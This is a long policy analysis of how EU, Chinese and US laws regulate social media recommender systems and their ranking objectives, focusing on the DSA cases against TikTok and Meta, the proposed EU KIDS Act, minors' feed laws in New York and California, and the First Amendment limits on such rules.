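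On 6 February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Digital Services Act, citing features including infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalized recommender (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission alleges that TikTok failed to assess properly how these features could harm users and disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also considers TikTok's remedies too weak, because people can easily dismiss the screen-time prompts and parents need time and skill to set up the parental controls.

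The Commission said TikTok should change "the basic design of its service". It suggested switching off infinite scroll over time, introducing effective screen-time breaks (including at night), and "adapting its recommender system". The first two suggestions are fairly specific, but the third could mean anything from a new objective to a small change in one weight. The full findings might explain it, but the Commission had not published them as of early March, according to Verfassungsblog (2026).

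TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means, according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

In July 2026 the Commission added a preliminary finding about minors' accounts. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), TikTok lets 16- and 17-year-olds make their accounts public and can then recommend their videos to any other user. An order to stop this would change which videos are available to recommend before scoring begins, but not the recommender's objective. The change would be easy to test by checking whether videos from 16- and 17-year-olds still appear in strangers' feeds.

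### TikTok and repetition

The finding of 6 November 2026 deals more directly with the ranking itself. It concerns what the Commission calls the "rabbit hole effect", in which someone who watches a few videos on a theme is shown more and more of them. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* gives sadness, isolation and body image as examples of themes that can harm people when repeated endlessly. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials told journalists this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged the engagement-based recommender of a major social media platform.

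The investigators studied about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" videos. One such video may be harmless, but the Commission is concerned about users seeing hundreds in a row.

The Commission alleges that TikTok failed to assess this risk adequately and that its countermeasures don't work. The Commission found that TikTok's "dispersion" system, which is meant to spread similar videos out, didn't reduce repetition enough. Refreshing the feed helped only briefly. Pressing "not interested" stopped working after a while, because the ranking gave viewing time priority over the user's request.

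The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, make user controls easier to find and use, and test its algorithm regularly. The demand about viewing time comes closest to regulating the objective of a default feed, because it would remove one of the main engagement signals from the ranking.

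#### What removing viewing time would do

Suppose TikTok has to choose between a weight-loss video and a gardening video for one user. The model predicts a 60% chance that the user will finish the weight-loss video, a 2% chance that they will like it and a 5% chance that they will press "not interested". The figures for the gardening video are 30%, 5% and 1%. The weights, invented for this example, are 1 for finishing, 2 for a like and −4 for "not interested". The weight-loss video scores 0.60 + 0.04 − 0.20 = 0.44 and the gardening video scores 0.30 + 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.36.

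| Scoring rule | Weight-loss video | Gardening video | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.44 | 0.36 | Weight loss |
| "Not interested" weight changed to −10 | 0.14 | 0.30 | Gardening |
| Viewing time removed | −0.16 | 0.06 | Gardening |
| Viewing time removed, opening the comments added | 0.34 | 0.16 | Weight loss |

Either of the first two changes puts the gardening video on top. The last row shows how a new term could cancel that effect. People who watch a video to the end are more likely to open its comments. If the chance of opening the comments is 10% for the weight-loss video and 2% for the gardening video, adding a term for it with a weight of 5 puts the weight-loss video back on top, even though TikTok would have removed viewing time.

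The demand is also ambiguous, because a recommender can use viewing time in two places. It may predict how long someone will watch each video and add the result to the video's score. It may also use that person's viewing history to predict likes and to search for candidate videos. If TikTok dropped only the prediction of viewing time, a user who had lingered over weight-loss videos would still get them as candidates. To disable viewing time completely, TikTok would have to stop using the viewing history too, which would change the service much more.

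Relying on explicit preferences also has limits. A like is explicit, but Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) observes that people sometimes like or share a video because they want a topic to get more attention, not because they want to see more of it. Someone with an eating disorder might also ask for exactly the videos the Commission is worried about, and matching stated preferences better would not protect that person.

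A limit on repetition would address the harm more directly. If no more than two videos in any twenty could be about weight loss, the system's ranking would matter less, and an outsider could check compliance by counting. The Commission's complaint about dispersion points towards such a limit, but its public list of demands doesn't include a number.

#### TikTok's reply and the possible fine

TikTok says the Commission's statements are "fundamentally inaccurate" and misrepresent how its platform works. It says it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. The company can now reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators.

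If the Commission confirms its view, it can impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, doesn't publish its revenue. Stokel-Walker cites a press report that the company hoped for as much as $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie puts it at around €10 billion. Either figure is about a thousand times the maximum penalty in the Dutch case, although the Commission could fine TikTok far less. AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026), a Reuters report, says a fine could come in 2027.

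TikTok can argue that repeated exposure to lawful videos doesn't cause "serious" harm to adults, or that nobody has shown that its ranking causes such harm. That argument is harder to win for teenagers because the threshold is lower for minors. TikTok can also argue that giving up viewing time is out of proportion to the risk. X made a similar argument about another part of the DSA, claiming that the Commission was interfering with its freedom to conduct a business. Isola recounts that the Commission rejected this because the law may limit that freedom where the limit is lawful, necessary and proportionate. The more TikTok stands to lose from a change, the more the case will depend on proportionality, and only TikTok has good data on that loss.

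The Commission could act sooner, because the DSA allows it to order interim measures during an investigation if users face a risk of serious damage. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie criticizes the Commission for leaving users exposed while the case goes on.

### Meta, X and the open cases

In July 2026 the Commission made a preliminary finding against Meta, similar to its February one against TikTok. According to Fabbri, the Commission said Meta had not adequately assessed how features such as "highly personalised recommendations" on Facebook and Instagram encourage compulsive use. The Commission has also been investigating rabbit holes on Meta's platforms since May 2024 but has not issued a finding on them.

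X is the only one of these companies to have received a final decision. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million for misleading users with its blue check marks, for shortcomings in its advertising archive and for restricting researchers' access to data. None of these breaches concerned ranking, and the Commission has been examining X's recommender separately. In January 2025 it told the company to hand over internal documents about the system and to keep records of later changes, and a year later it widened the inquiry to cover X's move to ranking based on its Grok model. Officials described the November finding against TikTok as the first direct challenge to engagement-based ranking, so the inquiry into X had evidently not produced such a challenge by then.

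Companies have also ended some cases by making commitments that the Commission then made binding. In August 2024 TikTok agreed to withdraw its TikTok Lite Rewards scheme, which gave users points for watching and liking videos, from the EU. In December 2025 it settled a dispute about advertising transparency the same way, as Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) reports. The first commitment removed an incentive to use the app more and the second opened up information about advertisements, but neither changed how TikTok orders videos.

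| Company | Subject | Relevance to ranking | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Addictive design | "Adapting" the recommender, without details | Preliminary finding, February 2026 |
| TikTok | Minors' accounts | Whose videos TikTok may recommend to strangers | Preliminary finding, July 2026 |
| TikTok | Repeated harmful recommendations | Less use of viewing time, more of explicit preferences | Preliminary finding, November 2026 |
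| TikTok | Advertising transparency | None | Binding commitments, December 2025 |
| Meta | Addictive design | Personalized recommendations as one cause of compulsive use | Preliminary finding, July 2026 |
| Meta | Rabbit holes | Repeated recommendations | Under investigation since May 2024 |
| X | Check marks, advertising archive, data access | None | Final decision and fine, December 2025 |

The cases about ranking concern well-being and minors. Article 34 also covers harm to elections and civic discourse, and a demand for accuracy or bridging would fit most naturally there. The Commission opened a separate case about TikTok and election risks in December 2024, after Romania annulled a presidential vote. But its five preliminary findings in the main TikTok case are about advertising, researchers' access to data, addictive design, minors and repetition. Regulators may find it easier to tell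 a company to show fewer weight-loss videos than to tell it which political posts to rank higher.

### Which changes came from the law

Two changes to what people see can be traced to the DSA with confidence. Very large platforms offer feeds without profiling because Article 38 requires them to, and Meta preserves Dutch users' choice of feed because a court ordered it to. Both changes affect only people who switch from the default feed. No final decision has yet required a platform to change how it ranks that feed.

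Some TikTok safeguards that could be mistaken for results of the DSA are older than the law. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, obtained by Bloomberg, concerning a 16-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2022. The teenager had been in a control group of about 10% of users from whom TikTok withheld design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. TikTok must therefore have introduced those changes before the EU adopted the DSA that October. The control group also let TikTok compare users with and without the safeguards, so it may already know a good deal about how well they work.

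After the Commission opened its case, TikTok described more measures in its yearly risk reports, but Isola finds that these were mostly screen-time tools, information and advisory bodies. A company may also have changed its ranking quietly to avoid trouble with the Commission. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether such a change was made for legal or commercial reasons, because platforms adjust their weights often and explain few of the adjustments.

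The sceptics predicted most of this. Companies produced explanations, reports and settings, while default feeds kept ranking mainly for engagement. But the DSA never required platforms to rank for a different aim, so its record can't show that such a rule would fail, only that little changes when a law lets companies manage risks in their own way and enforcement takes years.

The Dutch case gives stronger support to regulating features than to regulating objectives. A judge could open the app and see whether it kept a user's choice, and Meta made the change within about three months even though it had said this was impossible. The Commission has spent more than two and a half years on TikTok and has yet to issue a final decision on its recommender. The November finding gives supporters of a mandate some hope, because it shows that a regulator can ask for specific changes to a default ranking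 under a general duty to reduce harm. Officials also described it as preparing the way for the proposed KIDS Act.

Meta could find out fairly quickly why so few users choose the non-profiled feed. It knows how many Dutch users chose it before and after January 2026, and how many did in Belgium or Germany, where the order didn't apply. The 4% of users who kept the old interface until March could provide a better comparison if Meta picked them at random. If use of the feed rose from, say, 1% to 20% once users' choice lasted, inconvenience would explain much of the low take-up. If use barely changed, the case for changing the default would be stronger.

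TikTok's response will be the test for the default feed if the Commission confirms its November finding. Researchers could count how often similar videos follow one another in EU feeds before and after TikTok changes its ranking, and make the same count in countries where it keeps the old one. They would need to keep counting for at least a year, because TikTok could comply on the first day and recover the lost viewing time through later adjustments.

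## Laws that address the objective itself, and whether states may pass them

The DSA lets platforms choose their ranking objectives. On 17 September 2026 the European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act ("Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy"), which would limit that choice when the user is under 18. News coverage focused mainly on the act's age limit, which would stop children under 15 from opening their own accounts on most social networks and video platforms. Article 10, which covers recommenders, got less attention, although it would restrict the ranking formula more than anything in the DSA does.

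The Act is a proposal. It needs the support of the European Parliament and the member states (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*), and both can amend it. Amendments could weaken Article 10 or make it stricter. In 2025 a committee of the Parliament asked for an outright ban on engagement-based recommenders for minors, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025).

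### What Article 10 would require

Platforms would have to design recommenders so that they don't exploit a minor's vulnerability or attention. Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, lists four specific duties. For minors, a platform would have to:

- give "priority and primary weight" to the preferences that users explicitly state;
- switch off, by default, recommendations driven by implicit signals from the minor's behaviour;
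- stop using personal data collected outside the service;
- avoid suggesting content that puts a minor's privacy, safety or security at risk, including content that is risky only when repeated.

Platforms would also have to evaluate their recommenders with measures of quality, safety and mental health.

Most of this comes from guidelines on minors that the Commission published under the DSA in July 2025. The Knight-Georgetown Institute called them the first regulatory framework to distinguish implicit signals from explicit user input. The guidelines allow platforms to rely on implicit signals only when this is in the child's best interests, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025). A platform could argue that using viewing time meets this test because it helps children find videos they enjoy. The guidelines also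 aren't legally binding, though the KIDS Act would make parts of them so, as Galissaire explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (2026).

The rules could also affect adults. Galissaire notes that they apply by default unless an age check has shown that the user is over 18, so adults who have not proved their age would get the feed designed for minors. If many adults refused the check, the Act would change the default feed for a large part of the population.

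### What an engineer would have to change

Suppose a 16-year-old tells a video app that she likes football and fitness. The app is choosing between a football clip, which scores 0.6 for matching her stated interests, and a diet video, which scores 0.5. It predicts a 30% chance that she will finish the football clip and a 70% chance for the diet video. It weights stated interests at 10 and finishing at 5.

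| | Stated interests | Finishing the video | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football clip | 6.0 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Diet video | 5.0 | 3.5 | 8.5 |

With implicit signals off, the football clip leads by 6.0 to 5.0. If she turns them on, the diet video leads, even though her stated interests have twice the weight. This happens because the two videos differ by only 0.1 in how well they match her interests but by 0.4 in how likely she is to finish them. A term's influence depends on its weight multiplied by how much its values vary between videos. "Primary weight" would mean more if regulators defined it by results. They could require, for example, that stated preferences win in most cases where they and the user's behaviour favour different videos, and engineers could count how often this happens.

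To comply, the engineer would have to remove the finishing term from the score, give minors a separate search based on the accounts they follow and the topics they choose, and make predictions for them without using their viewing history.

The company would still decide much of what the girl sees. As Rijo summarizes it, the duty to switch off implicit signals covers signals from a minor's own behaviour, so a platform might argue that it could still learn from adults which football clips people finish. If her stated interests narrow the pool to 10,000 new clips and she watches 100, the platform could use adults' viewing habits to choose those 100.

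Companies will also argue about what counts as a stated preference. The Knight-Georgetown Institute counts topic choices, feedback and surveys, but likes, follows and replies are harder to classify. If a like counts as a stated preference, a platform could rank a teenager's feed mainly by predicted likes and claim to comply.

The duty on repetition requires the platform to keep a record of what it has shown. It could store the topic of each video and limit how often a topic comes up, without recording how long anyone watched. That would fit the 2025 guidelines, under which platforms should not capture all or most of a minor's activity, according to A&L Goodbody's *Protection of minors on online platforms*.

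The effect of the default would depend on how easily a teenager could change it. When Meta hid like counts by default, most users turned them back on, although hiding likes is a much smaller change than switching off most personalization. The guidelines forbid platforms from encouraging children to change protective settings, and a similar ban in the Act would probably matter a lot.

### Measuring mental health before a launch

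The evaluation duty could influence a company's launch decisions as well as its code, because teams would see measures of quality, safety and mental health beside the usual figures for viewing time. But the company could still release a change that made those measures worse, and ordinary tests can easily miss small harms.

Suppose a company tests a change by surveying 2,000 teenagers with the new feed and 2,000 with the old one. Chance alone would often produce differences of up to about 0.06 standard deviations in their average well-being. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the five new rankings together changed polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The company's test would usually miss a harm to well-being of that size, and it would need about 10,500 teenagers in each group to detect it even half the time. Ten such changes could add up to a quarter of a standard deviation without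 any of them failing a test. A holdout group, kept on the old feed for a year, would reveal the total, so a rule requiring one would be more useful than a rule requiring a survey before each launch.

Regulators would enforce the Act through the DSA's existing system, but companies would bear more of the burden. Rijo reports that large platforms would have to submit audited compliance plans within 30 days. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen says that "it is for platforms to show they are safe by design". Shifting the burden partly answers Dittmer's complaint that regulators now have to prove a breach without clear standards.

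Article 10 comes close to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's proposal that feeds give users what they want on reflection. The article doesn't require accuracy, deliberation or bridging. A teenager could ask for posts from only one political side and get them, and the Twitter study of stated preferences suggests that some people would ask for this.

### The Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, and it too has yet to pass. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) describes it and the KIDS Act as the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, the articles that create legal duties.

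The Digital Fairness Act would protect adults too, but less strongly, since it would mostly require off switches for features such as autoplay. With autoplay off, an adult would have to tap to start the next video, but the recommender could still choose the same video.

This leaves a large gap between the rules for minors and adults. A 17-year-old's feed would have to put stated preferences first. Once the user turned 18 and passed an age check, the platform could go back to ranking by viewing time, subject to the DSA's general duties on risk.

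### China's rules on favoured content

China already regulates by law which values companies' recommenders should serve. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect on 1 March 2022. Providers must uphold "mainstream" values and spread "positive energy", an official term for uplifting content that supports the Communist Party's line. They must also display approved material prominently in key places such as home screens, lists of trending searches and pop-up windows. The rules ban addictive designs and let users opt out of recommendations based on their personal traits, as Article 38 of the DSA later did.

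A company can promote government-approved material without changing its ranking objective. If an app reserves one place in every twenty for an official video, it can still rank the other nineteen by engagement. Editors can also choose trending topics by hand. So a government can get its messages in front of users without working out how to write its values into a formula.

There is little evidence of what the rules changed in ordinary feeds. Yingdan Lu and Jennifer Pan's *The Pervasive Presence of Chinese Government Content on Douyin Trending Videos* (2022) examined trending videos on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, from before the rules took effect. It found that accounts linked to the government already produced a large share of them. Most of these accounts' videos weren't about politics or the Party, and many were short and used bright, attention-grabbing images, like the videos of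 celebrities and ordinary users. This suggests that official accounts adapted to what held viewers' attention.

In November 2024 Chinese regulators began a campaign against problems that included repetitive recommendations and manipulated trending lists. They evidently thought the 2022 rules had not fixed these problems. Even a clear change in Chinese feeds would be hard to trace to the rules, because the authorities can also pressure companies through licensing, censorship orders and informal instructions. Democratic governments mostly lack these powers, so they can't assume a similar rule would have the same effect.

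### Feeds for minors in New York and California

American states have restricted the signals platforms may use to build minors' feeds instead of prescribing an objective. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, bars platforms from giving users under 18 an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The term covers feeds that select or order posts using information about the user or the user's device. Platforms may still show posts from accounts the child has chosen to follow. The state's attorney general released draft rules in September 2025, and the Act takes effect 180 days after the rules are finalized.

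California passed a similar law, SB 976, in 2024. It also limits a minor's time on a personalized feed to one hour a day unless a parent changes the setting. In September 2026 the state went further with AB 1709, which bans personalized feeds and autoplay for under-16s, according to Stanciuc's *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s* (2026).

These laws would change a feed differently from Article 10. Under New York's definition, a platform could rank posts by how many replies they get from all users, because that total isn't information about the particular child, so the post that provoked the most arguments could come first for everyone. Article 10 would allow more personalization, as long as it relied mainly on what the minor asked for.

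The US Congress is considering the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, which has passed the House of Representatives (Mackiewicz, 2026, *Is the Kids Online Safety Act the ‘Social Reckoning’*). Its name is confusingly similar to that of the EU proposal, but the two are unconnected.

Most of the feed rules in California's 2024 law have so far survived in court. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, was the first to challenge the law. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, mostly ruled against the group. The court found that whether a feed counts as a company's speech depends on how that feed works, so a trade group couldn't argue the point for all its members at once. The court did block a provision about showing minors the number of likes.

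Google, Meta and TikTok then brought their own cases. In August 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law for them (MediaPost, *California Can Enforce Social Media Recommendation Restrictions, Judge Says*, 2026). Later that month, Meta told a court that without quick relief it would "have to fundamentally transform its services" (MediaPost, *Platforms Petition Court To Block Kids Recommendation Restrictions*, 2026). California replied in October that personalized feeds are "habit-forming, addictive, and cause an array of harms to children" (MediaPost, *California To Court*, 2026).

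The Ninth Circuit had not yet ruled in early November, according to *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss* (Rijo, 2026). TikTok already sets a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18, so the requirement to get a parent's consent for a personalized feed is the bigger change for the company. The three companies are also challenging AB 1709. In *Banning Personalized Social Media Content Feeds for Minors Is Unproductive and Misguided*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) argues that the courts should block it.

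| Law | Users covered | Main effect on feeds | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU KIDS Act | Under 18, and anyone whose age is unproven | Stated preferences first, implicit signals off by default | Proposed September 2026 |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Consumers of all ages | Ways to switch off features such as autoplay | Proposed November 2026 |
| China's 2022 rules | All users | Official values shown prominently | In force since March 2022 |
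| New York SAFE for Kids Act | Under 18 | No personalized feed without a parent's consent | Signed 2024, takes effect 180 days after final rules |
| California SB 976 | Under 18 | Parental consent, one-hour default limit | Judge refused to block it in August 2026; companies appealed |
| California AB 1709 | Under 16 | No personalized feed or autoplay | Passed 2026, under challenge in federal court |

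### Is a feed speech?

The American cases depend on the First Amendment, which stops the government from restricting speech or dictating what private speakers say. A newspaper's choice of articles is protected, even when other people wrote them. If a feed resembles a newspaper's front page, a law that changes the order of the feed's posts interferes with the platform's speech.

The Supreme Court considered whether states may pass such laws in Moody v. NetChoice, decided in July 2024. Florida had barred large platforms from banning political candidates or lowering the visibility of posts by or about them. Texas had forbidden platforms to remove or demote posts because of the viewpoint they expressed. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that when a platform removes, labels or ranks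 posts in a feed such as Facebook's according to its own standards, it is making editorial choices that the First Amendment protects. Texas wanted to correct what it saw as a bias against conservatives, and the majority held that a state may not change private speech to achieve the balance of views it prefers.

That reasoning is a serious obstacle to a bridging mandate for American adults, because the usual argument for bridging is that feeds contain too much divisive speech and the government should change the mix. The problem is even more obvious with an accuracy mandate, since someone would have to judge what each post claims. Courts allow laws that depend on the content of speech only if they serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and few pass this test.

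Supporters of bridging could reply that a law could require it without naming a topic or viewpoint, because a bridging score depends only on who approved of a post. Courts are more lenient toward laws that don't depend on what speech says. But they also look at why a legislature passed a law, and a legislature that wanted to reduce partisan hostility would be trying to change what people read about politics.

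In a footnote, the Moody majority left open the question of feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online" and apply no content standards of their own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that an algorithm that simply gives users whatever it predicts they will like might deserve different treatment. Such a feed might not express any view the company holds.

Few large platforms have a feed like that, because most also rank by quality and apply rules against certain content. A court would have to decide how much of the company's own judgement a feed must reflect to count as expressive. A company would therefore strengthen its free-speech defence by adding more of its own values to the ranking, and a platform that ranked purely by viewing time would be the easiest to regulate.

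The free-speech defence can also work against the companies that use it. In August 2024, in Anderson v. TikTok, a federal appeals court considered the death of a ten-year-old girl who had copied a dangerous "challenge" from a video that TikTok recommended. The court relied on Moody to treat the recommendation as TikTok's own speech, so TikTok couldn't use the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. If other courts agree, calling its feed speech will help protect a company from regulators but weaken its defence when injured users sue.

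California's laws avoid some of these problems because they apply to a feed based on the data it uses, not on what its posts say. They also cover only minors, whom states have more freedom to protect. A law requiring accuracy or bridging in adults' feeds would have neither advantage.

The EU has a different legal constraint. In *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, Dreyer explains that judging media content for young people has traditionally been left to member states because it falls under cultural policy. The KIDS Act regulates design features regardless of content, so the Commission can base it on the EU's power to regulate the internal market. A duty to rank accurate posts higher would require judgements about content and would be harder to justify on that basis.

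### Who decides what a good feed is?

A rule can be lawful and still give a government too much influence over public debate. Someone has to choose the fact-checkers for an accuracy score or the groups whose agreement counts as bridging. A governing party could pick fact-checkers who are gentle with it, and its successor could replace them.

Even Article 10 requires some of these choices. Letting minors say what they prefer keeps the government out of most decisions about content, but "quality" and "mental-health outcomes" still need definitions. A regulator might count a drop in anxiety as an improvement, while some teenagers might accept more anxiety to follow a war closely. Ovadya would leave such decisions to citizens' assemblies. This would make it harder for a governing party to control the decisions, although a platform used in a hundred countries might then need a separate answer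 for each.

#### Bridging and minority views

Bridging can disadvantage a group that is small and unpopular on both sides. Suppose a platform has 100 users in two political camps of 50, and five people in each camp belong to an ethnic minority. A member of the minority posts about mistreatment by the police. All ten minority members approve, but only a fifth of the other users do, so approval in each camp is 14 of 50, or 28%. Another user posts a joke mocking the minority. No minority members approve, but 60% of the other users do, so approval in each camp is 27 of 50, or 54%. A third user posts about road repairs, and 70% of every group approves.

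| Post | Approval in each camp | Approval in the minority | Lowest approval among the three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police mistreatment | 28% | 100% | 20% |
| Mocking joke | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| Road repairs | 70% | 70% | 70% |

If the platform ranks posts only by agreement between the two camps, the joke ranks above the complaint. The platform can prevent this by dividing users into three groups, the minority and the rest of each camp, and scoring each post by its lowest approval in any group. The joke then scores zero. But the complaint still ranks far below the post about roads, and someone has to decide which minorities count as groups. The Community Notes model infers the main divide from ratings, but a minority of ten people in a hundred has little influence on where that divide falls.

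A feed that strongly favoured agreement would have given low scores to some causes that most people now admire. In 1961 Gallup found that 61% of Americans disapproved of the Freedom Riders, who challenged racial segregation on interstate buses, and 22% approved. Such a feed might have kept their message from many people who later changed their minds.

Engagement ranking doesn't necessarily treat minorities better, since a small group produces few clicks and a joke at its expense may produce many. But it does sometimes give an unpopular cause a large audience because the cause angers people, and activists would lose that advantage under bridging. A platform could reduce the loss by applying bridging only to posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. A minority's posts would then still reach its followers, though fewer strangers would see them.

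#### Is it manipulation?

Some people object to any feed built to change attitudes, even if the change seems good. *Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation* (Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. By that standard, a platform that quietly ranked hostile posts lower to make voters like each other more would be much closer to manipulation than one that announced its bridging score and let people turn it off. Disclosure may not be enough if people forget about it. Most participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X noticed no effect, although they had agreed to take part.

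Warmer feelings can also come from missing information. If a politician proposes closing polling stations in areas that vote for the other side, voters there have good reason to feel hostile. A ranking that moved news of the proposal down the feed might reduce polarization by keeping them ignorant of it. This objection is weaker when a ranking demotes insults and exaggeration but not reports of what politicians have done. Existing scores don't reliably separate such reports from insults and exaggeration, and Jia and colleagues' scale for undemocratic practices was their weakest.

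#### Engagement is a choice too

Supporters of mandates reply that feeds already promote values. A company that counts a reply ten times as much as a like has chosen to value provoking an answer over pleasing a reader. X's algorithm shifted some users' political opinions, and even a chronological feed favours people who post often. Every way of ordering posts favours someone, so a legislature that required bridging would be replacing one set of values with another.

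This is a good answer to anyone who describes engagement ranking as neutral, but a weaker argument for letting the state choose the objective. A company that dislikes an opposition party can make the party's posts harder to find on one platform, but a government could do so on every platform at once, and it has a direct interest in the next election. Users can also leave a platform more easily than they can avoid a national law, although their choice is limited because most large platforms rank mainly by engagement and their friends may all be on the same one.

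The risk is smaller when the state chooses a procedure and lets users decide what content it favours. A rule that gives the most weight to users' stated preferences would be hard for a government to use against its critics. A bridging rule, which favours posts that people in opposing groups both like, would be easier to abuse if it had a public formula, because whoever defined the groups could influence which posts scored well. An accuracy rule would be the most dangerous, since a government that controlled the fact-checks could directly lower the ranking of its opponents' posts.

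Legislators in the EU and the American states have so far mostly followed the advice to regulate something other than the objective. They have restricted data, changed defaults and involved parents, and American courts have been more willing to accept such rules than attempts to rebalance political speech. Supporters of a mandate have their best example in Article 10, which would regulate the weights, but it is still a draft and covers only minors. There is not yet evidence from any of these laws on the sceptics' main question, whether a company that changed its formula would end up optimising for engagement again.

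The age limits would make this unusually easy to test. If Article 10 passes, researchers could compare people's feeds a month before and a month after they turn 18 and prove their age. The two groups would be almost identical in age and experience, so a sharp change in what they saw would probably come from the law. If the difference was large in the first year but had nearly disappeared by the third, companies would most likely have found other ways to rank minors' feeds for engagement.

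## Checking from outside whether a platform has complied

Comparing users' feeds before and after their eighteenth birthdays would require data that outsiders now find harder to get. Twitter, now X, withdrew free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used research tool, a year later. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, raises this problem when discussing a settlement, still subject to court approval, in which Meta agreed to set time limits and late-night restrictions by default for American teenagers. Without better access to data, people outside the company may be unable to find out whether such measures work.

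An outsider can see a time limit on the screen, but has to infer a ranking objective from code, the feeds it produces, company records or experiments.

### Code, test accounts and volunteers

An inspector who reads the weights in a platform's ranking formula learns which actions count towards the score and by how much. This is the best way to catch a plain breach. If a law bans a term for viewing time, the inspector can see whether the term is still in the formula without using statistics. But the weights multiply the predictions of a trained model, so two platforms with the same weights can produce different feeds. Published code may also differ from the code the company runs, and it leaves out the launch tests that determine what the company changes next.

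Test accounts show how a feed responds to a particular signal. Suppose TikTok says it has stopped using viewing time. An auditor opens 200 pairs of new accounts with the same age, country and stated interests. One account in each pair watches weight-loss videos to the end, while the other swipes past them after a second. Neither likes or shares anything. If viewing time no longer matters, both sets should then receive about the same number of weight-loss videos. If these videos make up 8% of one set's feed and 2% of the other's, TikTok is still using viewing time or something closely tied to it.

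Such a test can't show how many real people have the same experience, and a company may recognize artificial accounts and treat them differently. It also can't identify the whole objective, since ranking by predicted likes could fill a feed with the same videos as ranking by viewing time. A finding about harm is easier to reach. Amnesty International's *European Commission must urgently enforce landmark law to stop TikTok’s addictive harms* (2026) describes research in France that found TikTok drew young people interested in mental health into spirals of videos, some romanticizing self-harm.

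Volunteers can provide some of the evidence by donating their viewing histories or installing an extension that records their feeds. These data show what real people saw, including how often similar videos followed one another, but not which posts the platform passed over, so outsiders can't tell from them whether a different ranking was available. People who agree to share their data may also use the app differently from people who refuse.

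### Audits and data requests under the DSA

Article 37 of the DSA requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Auditors can see internal records that other outsiders can't, so they could examine launch tests as well as code. But they check a company against its legal duties, which means they can ask whether it assessed a risk properly, but have no legal standard for saying that its feed should bridge more.

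The way a company groups its risks can also make its reports hard to check. Isola notes that Facebook and Instagram don't list physical and mental well-being as a separate risk area in their reports, because Meta considers it relevant to every risk area. The reports therefore contain no dedicated analysis of how engagement-driven features affect well-being.

*Recommender systems research under the EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act* (Vinagre, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2024) describes three ways Article 40 opens company data to outsiders. The Commission and national regulators can demand data to check compliance. Researchers can ask a platform directly for publicly available data. For other data, they must apply to a national regulator to become "vetted researchers". They need to belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the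 data secure and publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it sends the request to the company, which can ask for amendments before handing over the data. The research must concern systemic risks or the measures against them.

The European Commission adopted the detailed rules for vetted access, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), in July 2025, and the process opened that October. By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for data from social media platforms. The Commission gave illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features as examples of the applications' subjects, but not how feeds rank posts. On 20 May, Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data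 are under review* (2026) reported that, according to a Commission official, no researcher had yet obtained access, though the process was improving. Vetted access had therefore produced no evidence about any platform's ranking almost seven months after the process opened.

The kind of data researchers get could remain a problem even if approval gets faster. Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that because the DSA never defines "data", companies can narrow the word to ready-made, anonymized and aggregated datasets. Suppose TikTok reports that weight-loss videos make up 3% of all views. That could mean they make up 3% of what each user watches, or that 3% of users watch almost nothing else. A researcher would need data on individual feeds to tell which.

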